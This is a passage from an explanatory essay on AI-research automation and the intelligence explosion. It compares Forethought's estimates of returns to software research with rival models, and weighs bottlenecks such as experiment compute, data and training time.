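Kokotajlo and Lifland give much higher multipliers for later systems, 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for an AI system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The increases come from greater skill, with no change in speed or numbers. The eight friends' median estimate was that the best researchers' "research taste", their ability to choose experiments and learn from them, lets them make progress 3.25 times as fast as median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher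 as two such steps above the best human, so they multiply 25 by 3.25² to get roughly 250. The 2,000 is a similar but rougher extrapolation.

Such systems would arrive only after AI had improved itself, so their multipliers aren't part of the first jump. But they suggest a way to reach a hundredfold pace without millions of times more copies. By Amdahl's law, a task that takes 10% of the time and can't go any faster seems to limit the overall speed-up to 10 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a researcher with better taste can learn more from each experiment, even if the experiment takes as long.

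Forethought's formula counts more copies and faster thinking but leaves out differences in skill. Chan and colleagues also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, makes research taste central and calls parallel workers "a much less natural unit". However, the evidence for multipliers in the hundreds is eight people's opinions about differences among humans, extrapolated well beyond the human range.

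### Why Forethought settles on 8 times

Forethought considered these estimates for software progress:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, which automates less than all research | 5 times |
| Five researchers, asked directly | 10 times |
| Economic formula | 15 times |
| Poll on working with less computing power | 21 times |
| Five researchers, asked about separate sources | 28 times |
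| Superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027*, which is more capable than Forethought assumes | 417 times |

Without the 417, the geometric mean is about 13 times. Forethought chose a lower central value of 8 because earlier AI systems will probably have made the easy improvements. If full automation could make software progress 30 times as fast, somewhat weaker systems might already have made it 10 times as fast, so the last step to full automation would add only a factor of three. The remaining improvements would also be harder to find, which would reduce the speed-up even when measured against the 2020–2024 pace.

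Forethought tested a version of its model in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one stayed close to 60%. This only partly answers the objection, because Forethought also assumed higher returns to research and more room for improvement in that version, to account for its earlier starting point.

Forecasters have struggled to predict how much AI systems speed up research before it is fully automated. The AI Futures Project found in 2025 that its previous model had overestimated this effect, partly because of a programming error. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the current acceleration "very unexpected", citing METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

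Forethought gives equal probability to each doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32 times, which implies a one-in-four chance that it exceeds 16 times. A first jump to 100 times is outside this range.

With computing power fixed, overall progress moves at half these multiples, or 1 to 16 times its old pace. At the bottom of the range, faster software progress only makes up for the lost hardware growth, so a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute still takes three years. The same gain takes nine months at the central estimate and just over two months at the top, if the pace stays constant after the first jump and software can improve that much.

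## Would the speed-up keep growing or fade?

In Forethought's central estimate, full automation makes software progress about 8 times faster in one jump. After that, better software speeds up progress further by letting the same chips do more research. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows progress.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fades.

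If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continued without limit, software would double infinitely many times within eight months.

Whether the speed-up grows or fades depends on whether each doubling of software takes less or more than twice as much research as the one before. If it takes exactly twice as much, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

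### The equation behind *r*

Economists usually describe these effects with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. When experiment compute stays constant, Forethought's version of it simplifies to

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *L*^*p* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

Here *S* is the level of software, d*S*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *L* is the amount of research labour and *a* is a constant. The exponents *p* and *β* stand for two penalties.

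The exponent *p* measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress. At *p* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. Forethought's central value is 0.3, at which doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. That value is 0.6 for parallel work multiplied by 0.5 for labour's share of research, both of which were also used to estimate the first jump.

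The exponent *β* shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *S* gives

growth rate of software = *a* × *L*^*p* / *S*^*β*.

Forethought's central value for *β* is 0.25, so each doubling of software slows its growth by 16% if the number of researchers stays the same.

After full automation, the number of researchers doesn't stay the same. Software that is twice as good provides twice as much AI labour on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Substituting this into the equation gives

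growth rate of software = constant × *S*^(*p* − *β*).

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, *r* = *p*/*β*, are above 1. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls. Forethought's central values give *r* = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 23% through extra labour and lowers it by 16% because new ideas become harder to find, for a net increase of 3.5%.

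Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI does any research, because the same equation applies to human researchers. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows *r* times as fast. An *r* of 1.4 means software doubles 1.4 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

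| Step | Change | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Companies use up easier ideas before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

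The 1.4 comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which compared the number of computer vision researchers with the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a given level. Forethought considers this the best data available, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Image recognition may also differ from language modelling, and counting researchers misses any change in their average skill.

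The first adjustment doubles the estimate. A company that needs half as much computing power for training can use the same chips to train a more capable model. Forethought assumes this gain in capability is as useful as doubling the number of AI copies twice. This conversion is speculative. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. From here on, a doubling of "software" means any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. When Forethought counts only the savings in computing power needed to run AI, it gets an *r* of about 1 to 2, before any reduction for fixed hardware.

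The increase to 4 reflects gains from fine-tuning, better prompts, and tools that help a finished model work through a problem. Forethought warns that these techniques may soon bring diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement.

The next two steps correct for hardware growth during the years the data cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Forethought lowers the estimate only slightly, to 3, because the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before.

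More hardware also lets researchers find algorithms that work only at larger scales, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements. To remove this advantage from its estimate, Forethought uses an OpenAI study that tracked efficiency at a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch's data, so Forethought multiplies 3 by 9/16. But the two studies also cover different years, so hardware may not explain the whole difference. Together, the two reductions for fixed hardware lower *r* by somewhat more than half. Forethought's earlier paper halved *r* to account for both effects, from a range of 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2.

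For the final step, Forethought assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling and that *r* falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling. This means *r* drops by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of improvement, or by about 0.5 by 2030. Both assumptions are guesses. If the ceiling were 20 orders of magnitude away, *r* in 2030 would be about 1.4 instead of 1.2.

The final estimate is close to the original 1.4 only because the increases, which multiply *r* by 2.9, nearly cancel out the reductions, which divide it by 3.4. A small change in one step can therefore decide whether progress accelerates. If the value of greater capability is set at 1.7 instead of 2, *r* is 1.0, and if it is set at 2.5, *r* is 1.5. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which implies about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1.

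### Estimates from other fields

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

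Forethought also lists estimates from further afield:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Data efficiency of AI systems that learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics chips used for AI | About 5 |
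| Computer hardware | About 7 |

The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. It comes from comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

These numbers are compatible with a well-known finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In Jones's equation, that means *β* is above zero, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. But *r* can still be above 1. Ideas got harder to find in chips, for example, yet the *r* for chips is among the highest in the table because performance grew much faster than research effort. Still, Forethought notes that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and AI research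 may become more like those fields as it matures.

All the estimates for AI share some weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates measure the efficiency of training, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a model. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field. If ideas come from a neighbouring field whose workforce grows at a different rate, the estimate of *r* will be too high or too low.

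### How quickly would the pace build?

An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but the acceleration can be slow. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software doubles the pace *p*(1 − 1/*r*) times. Forethought gives the example of *r* = 2.5, which is close to its median for cases where progress accelerates at all. With *p* = 0.3, the result is

0.3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.18.

The pace therefore doubles once for every five or six doublings of software. A tenfold increase in pace takes about 18 doublings of software, and a hundredfold increase takes about 37, which is roughly a 100 billion-fold improvement in software. At the central estimate of *r* = 1.2, even a tenfold increase in pace takes 66 doublings.

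The 11 orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings, are in Forethought's unit, which measures an improvement by how many extra copies it is worth. The gain in effective compute is smaller. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months in this unit. Software progress alone takes two years, or eight doublings, to increase effective compute tenfold. By this conversion, 37 doublings increase effective compute by about 4.6 orders of magnitude, or 40,000-fold.

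The same arithmetic shows how long a gain of 100 to 10,000 times would take. The table assumes that *p* is 0.3, that *r* stays constant, and that the first jump makes software progress 8 times as fast, so that software initially doubles every 11 days.

| *r* | 100-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 years | 150 years | 1,800 years |
| 0.7 | 13 months | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
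| 1 | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 4.7 months | 6.2 months | 7.4 months |
| 2.5 | 2.8 months | 3.0 months | 3.1 months |

A gain of this size doesn't require further acceleration after the first jump. At *r* = 1, the pace never rises above the level set by that jump, and AI still improves 10,000-fold in a year. A higher *r* shortens this by a few months, while a low *r* can add decades or centuries. In the middle of the table, the size of the first jump matters as much as *r*. If software progress became 2 times as fast instead of 8, every entry would be four times as long.

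The times in the bottom row are almost equal because, with a constant *r* of 2.5, software would become infinite after 3.2 months. That can't happen, since *r* must fall as software approaches its ceiling.

### Why another calculation gives faster acceleration

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get an exponent of 1.40 on research labour and a *β* of 1.01. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.39, well below the 2.5 in Forethought's example. Yet each doubling of software produces 0.39 doublings of the pace, more than twice as many as in that example.

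Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so the pace is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double today. On that assumption, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 17 months. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

Most of the difference comes from *p*. Chan and colleagues leave out bottlenecks from computing power and data, so they don't reduce their exponent of 1.40 for labour. With that exponent, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times for Forethought's 0.3. If *r* and the first doubling time stay the same, lowering *p* to 1 lengthens the time for a tenfold increase from 17 months to 23. With 0.6, which keeps Forethought's penalty for parallel work but ignores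 the need for experiment compute, the increase takes about three years. With 0.3, it takes six years and 40 doublings of software.

Historical growth rates can't easily settle which value is right. They show how fast software improved as research effort grew, which determines the ratio of *p* to *β* but not either value on its own. Two forecasters can therefore agree on *r* and disagree by years about how long the acceleration would take. An exponent above 1 is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so 17 months looks optimistic as an estimate of the acceleration alone.

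The calculation is conservative in another respect, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any initial jump from automation. If automation immediately made software progress 8 times as fast, then by their numbers the pace would reach 10 times today's level about two weeks later.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Forethought's equation applies when AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues developed a more general test that also works while humans still do some of it. They draw AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect algorithms, AI capabilities, researchers and chips. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

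The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops that lead from better algorithms back to the discovery of further improvements add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power.

Under Forethought's central values, software that is 1% better raises the amount of improvement per month by 0.75% (1 − *β*) with the same number of researchers. It also provides 1% more AI labour, which adds 0.3%. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold, which matches an *r* of 1.2. If AI did only part of the research and its extra labour added 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the total would be 0.85, and progress would slow down unless people added more researchers or chips.

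Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much algorithms have improved in return for extra research effort, including experiment compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this return at about 1. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in algorithms made AI useful enough to increase total research effort by more than 1%. In their rough calculation, AI does not yet contribute that much, but its contribution is growing.

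The return is uncertain because the main estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and algorithms are improving no faster than that, the return has fallen below 1.

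Elasticities can also change as AI improves, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs almost no computing power, overall efficiency only doubles, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some techniques also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the maximum possible speed, it can get only twice as fast.

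One small experiment suggests that spurts like this already happen. AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns diminished much faster than those of human contributors. Their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The results come from a single run on a very small model, so they are weak evidence of what better agents could do.

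A spurt could also remain narrow. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, so AI might become extremely good at optimising them while improving more slowly at work where success is harder to check. In that case, efficiency gains would speed up without a similar speed-up in most of what people use AI for.

Other loops make acceleration more likely. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that help produce better AI. The total could exceed 1 with these loops included, even if software alone falls short. These loops take longer, though, because companies have to buy and install hardware.

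### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Forethought's equation treats an improvement in ability as equivalent to some number of extra copies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this lets quantity substitute for any level of skill. The equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

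Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Research needs every task, so doing more of one kind of work can only partly make up for a shortage of another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. With Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would increase a company's research capacity less than sixfold. On 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks but has the same computing power, so each task gets less AI labour. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and the slower one limits the overall pace.

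Each has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates and concludes that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, measured in doublings, is 1.07. But the four efficiency estimates range from 3.2-fold a year down to less than 1.1-fold, and the lowest excludes improvements that work only at larger scale.

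Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system succeeds at half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold, but this assumes that tasks in AI research have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks.

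Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Which returns are above 1? | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than better data on everything else combined.

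The model leaves out experiment compute and assumes that some tasks always remain for people. It treats AI that becomes better than the best human at a task only as more efficient, so it also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Tadepalli therefore considers the model unsuitable for a world in which AI does all the research. Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, and the question would again be whether AI labour becomes cheaper faster than ideas become harder to find. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, it would, but only just. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by about 5%.

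## Could compute, data or training time cap the speed-up?

In the feedback loop behind *r*, better software provides more AI labour, which improves the software further. The loop leaves out the chips a company needs to test ideas, the data it needs for training and the time it takes to train each new model. If any of these runs short, extra AI researchers may have little useful work to do.

### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

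Researchers who are short of chips can design their experiments more carefully or work out in advance which ones aren't worth running. The elasticity of substitution measures how far labour can replace experiment compute like this. Nordhaus used the same measure for labour and information capital.

Suppose a company's research labour rises 1,000-fold while its experiment compute stays fixed. At the start, 1% more of either input raises research output by 0.5%. If the elasticity is *σ*, output rises by a factor of

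(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes a square root, and output rises 32-fold.

| Elasticity | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
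| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

These figures leave out the penalty for working in parallel, which would lower the gains. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1. Any value below 1 eventually limits research output, but at 0.893 the limit is so high that it would hardly matter for a long time. At 0.7, a company's research output gets most of the way to its limit as soon as the company automates.

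*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that with an elasticity below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. With an elasticity above 1, compute matters less and less as labour grows. In Forethought's equation, the exponent on labour would eventually rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which would raise the central estimate of *r* from 1.2 to 2.4.

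### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company trying to keep its costs down increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

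However, the amount of compute may be the wrong measure if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best one, because each experiment then takes more compute as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

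The answer reverses because a single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else, but buyers who spend a larger share even as the price rises probably can't do without it.

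Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is doubtful because, if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.893 when compute prices are calculated another way.

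The second estimate, if correct, would especially constrain a company with fixed hardware. Better algorithms don't let it run more near-frontier experiments, because they make the experiments and the full training run more efficient in the same proportion. The company would have to learn more from smaller experiments. If AI researchers could get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve these methods. They consider the evidence on compute mixed and want more data.

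### The case for a short-lived explosion

Without good data on AI research, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett look to other industries for some guidance in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They say a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only labour. But they expect research to need experiments too, and they cite an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, they argue, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

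They also point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show whether labour could replace them. Their other evidence is that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research in many fields without dramatically speeding it up.

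An elasticity of 0.7 would lengthen Forethought's forecast from months to years. If automation immediately raised research output to the table's limit of 5 times, and software progress became 5 times as fast, software would at first double in 18 days. Each doubling would then take 19% longer than the last, because ideas get harder to find and more AI labour no longer helps. With Forethought's other central values, a 100-fold gain in effective compute would take about 4 years instead of 4.7 months, and a 1,000-fold gain about 17 years instead of 6 months. Both are slower than ordinary progress with growing hardware, which at tenfold growth a year would take two years for a 100-fold gain and three years for a 1,000-fold gain.

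Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is of low quality and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more, but they still consider a software explosion unlikely by default. The comparison with manufacturing is weak, because a researcher can sometimes make up for a missing experiment by thinking harder, which a factory worker can't do for a missing machine. But no better estimate rules out an elasticity of 0.7, which alone would prevent a thousandfold gain within a year on fixed hardware.

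### Do better algorithms need more hardware?

Fixed hardware could also limit how much a company gains from a good idea. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

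They began with a small model of modern design and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. Even including other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

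Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes with two designs, the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the older LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that an early type of Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. A developer limited to 10^16 calculations per training run, a tiny amount by current standards, would have gained only about 20-fold.

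A company with fixed hardware could therefore improve more slowly than the historical record suggests. Forethought already multiplies *r* by 9/16 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to explore. A 20-fold gain contains only 37% as many doublings as a 3,360-fold gain. Using that 37% instead of 9/16 would lower Forethought's central estimate of *r* from 1.2 to about 0.8, and progress would slow over time.

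Fixed hardware probably wouldn't prevent large efficiency gains, because a leading company would already have a great deal of it. If a company had still been using LSTMs in 2023, switching to an early Transformer would have made its training 352 times as efficient without any more chips. Another invention of that kind would be enough for a 100-fold gain. Hardware growth may also be why researchers have found so many methods that work better at larger scale. With fixed hardware, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they already have.

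Recognising such an invention may be the harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best methods may look unimpressive in small tests, and that some might make a small model worse. This supports the view in Whitfill and Wu's second analysis that researchers need near-frontier experiments.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation to 2023 scale from experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the result. The study also covers inventions only up to 2023, which leaves out most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts.

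### What if 10% of the work can't go faster?

Even with plenty of chips, a few slow tasks can hold back a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up all but 10 days of the work. If AI does the other 90 days' work 10 times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, those 10 days remain, so the project can never go more than 10 times as fast.

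To make research 100 times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 99% of the work, and to make it 1,000 times as fast, at least 99.9%.

The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs exactly the same mix of tasks. The limit is higher if researchers can replace some of the remaining work with more of the automated work. For example, Tadepalli's 370-fold limit for automating 90% of tasks corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between automated and remaining tasks.

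The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining work. If the share that AI can't speed up halved every six months, the limit would double every six months and go from 10 to 100 times in about 20 months. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply with a model of the wider economy. In the model, progress in one field, such as chip design, makes research in other fields more productive, and economic growth pays for more research. Bottlenecks then don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

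However, this is only a partial answer for a forecast about software alone. Davidson and colleagues include progress in other sectors in the feedback loop, so their result shows that software research may not have to produce all of the acceleration. It doesn't show that AI could improve 1,000-fold within months on the same chips. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

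Epoch AI gives a reason to expect many such tasks. Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others require skills such as handling samples, using equipment or directing a study. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will probably automate much of the rest of the economy before it can fully take over research. AI research is easier to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. Still, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

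After full automation, the 10% example applies mainly to steps that take time no matter who does them, such as waiting for a model to train.

### Can progress outrun a three-month training run?

Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. If every improved AI system needed a new run before it could join the research, a company could produce at most four generations in a year. With four generations, a 1,000-fold gain would require each to be 5.6 times as good as the last in effective compute, and a 10,000-fold gain would require each to be 10 times as good. Long training runs therefore don't rule out gains of this size, but each run would have to bring a big improvement. Ord derives that the time between generations must shrink towards zero for growth to reach infinity, but finite gains don't require this.

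A company can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by training the same model on new tasks or giving it better tools. It can then use the improved version for research much sooner. Nobody knows how much a company can gain this way before it needs a new base model.

A company could also use some of the progress to shorten training. If algorithms become 10 times as efficient, it can keep its 90-day run and get 10 times the effective compute, or train a model as good as the old one in 9 days. It could split the gain and get about 3 times the effective compute from a 28-day run.

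Forethought tested a version of its model in which companies use part of their software progress to make training faster as AI progress accelerates. Its main conclusion was still that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a radically new approach to AI. This conclusion is broad enough that a moderate delay would not change it.

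The delay from shortening training runs may be moderate. A company that cuts a 90-day run to 9 days needs a 10-fold gain in efficiency just to keep the same effective compute. If it also wants 100 times more effective compute, it needs a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. At Forethought's central estimate, the extra factor of 10 takes about six weeks. This delay matters less for larger gains, because the company needs the extra factor only once.

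Forethought also assumes that people never pause the process to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. A company that stopped for two months after each three-month run would complete only two full cycles a year. To achieve a 1,000-fold gain in that year, each new model would have to be about 32 times as good as the last. Unlike training, such reviews wouldn't get shorter just because algorithms became more efficient.

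### Is there enough data?

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and AI labour doesn't directly produce more of it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are better than they are.

Better use of data can delay this problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. The choice of data matters too. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, training on one newer dataset was reportedly 10 times as efficient, although most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

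In some fields, AI systems can also create their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the results, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. This has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check a proof or run tests on code. The approach also suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the model learns faster.

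Data is harder to get in biology, where an experiment may need living cells, take weeks and give an unclear result. Even a very large AI workforce would have to wait for the results, so a shortage of data might slow progress in biology much more than it slows the search for better algorithms.

Making data this way uses a lot of computing power, because the model has to produce and check many failed attempts for each useful one. If the amount of hardware is fixed, that leaves fewer chips to run AI researchers and their experiments, so solving the data problem could make the compute problem worse.

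### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Even without a single bottleneck, the feedback loop could be too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. In his view, returns diminish sharply, keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

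Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop is too weak today, but by a much smaller margin. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, so it would have to be about 1.7 times as large.

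Both estimates use data from when people still did much of the research. As AI takes over more of it, each improvement in AI should speed up research more, so the loop could be much stronger by the time research is fully automated. If Naam's figure still held at that point, *r* would be only about 0.1 to 0.2. Even with an *r* of 0.4 and a first jump to 8 times the old pace, a 100-fold gain from software alone would take 12 years.

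## How far can AI improve before it reaches a limit?

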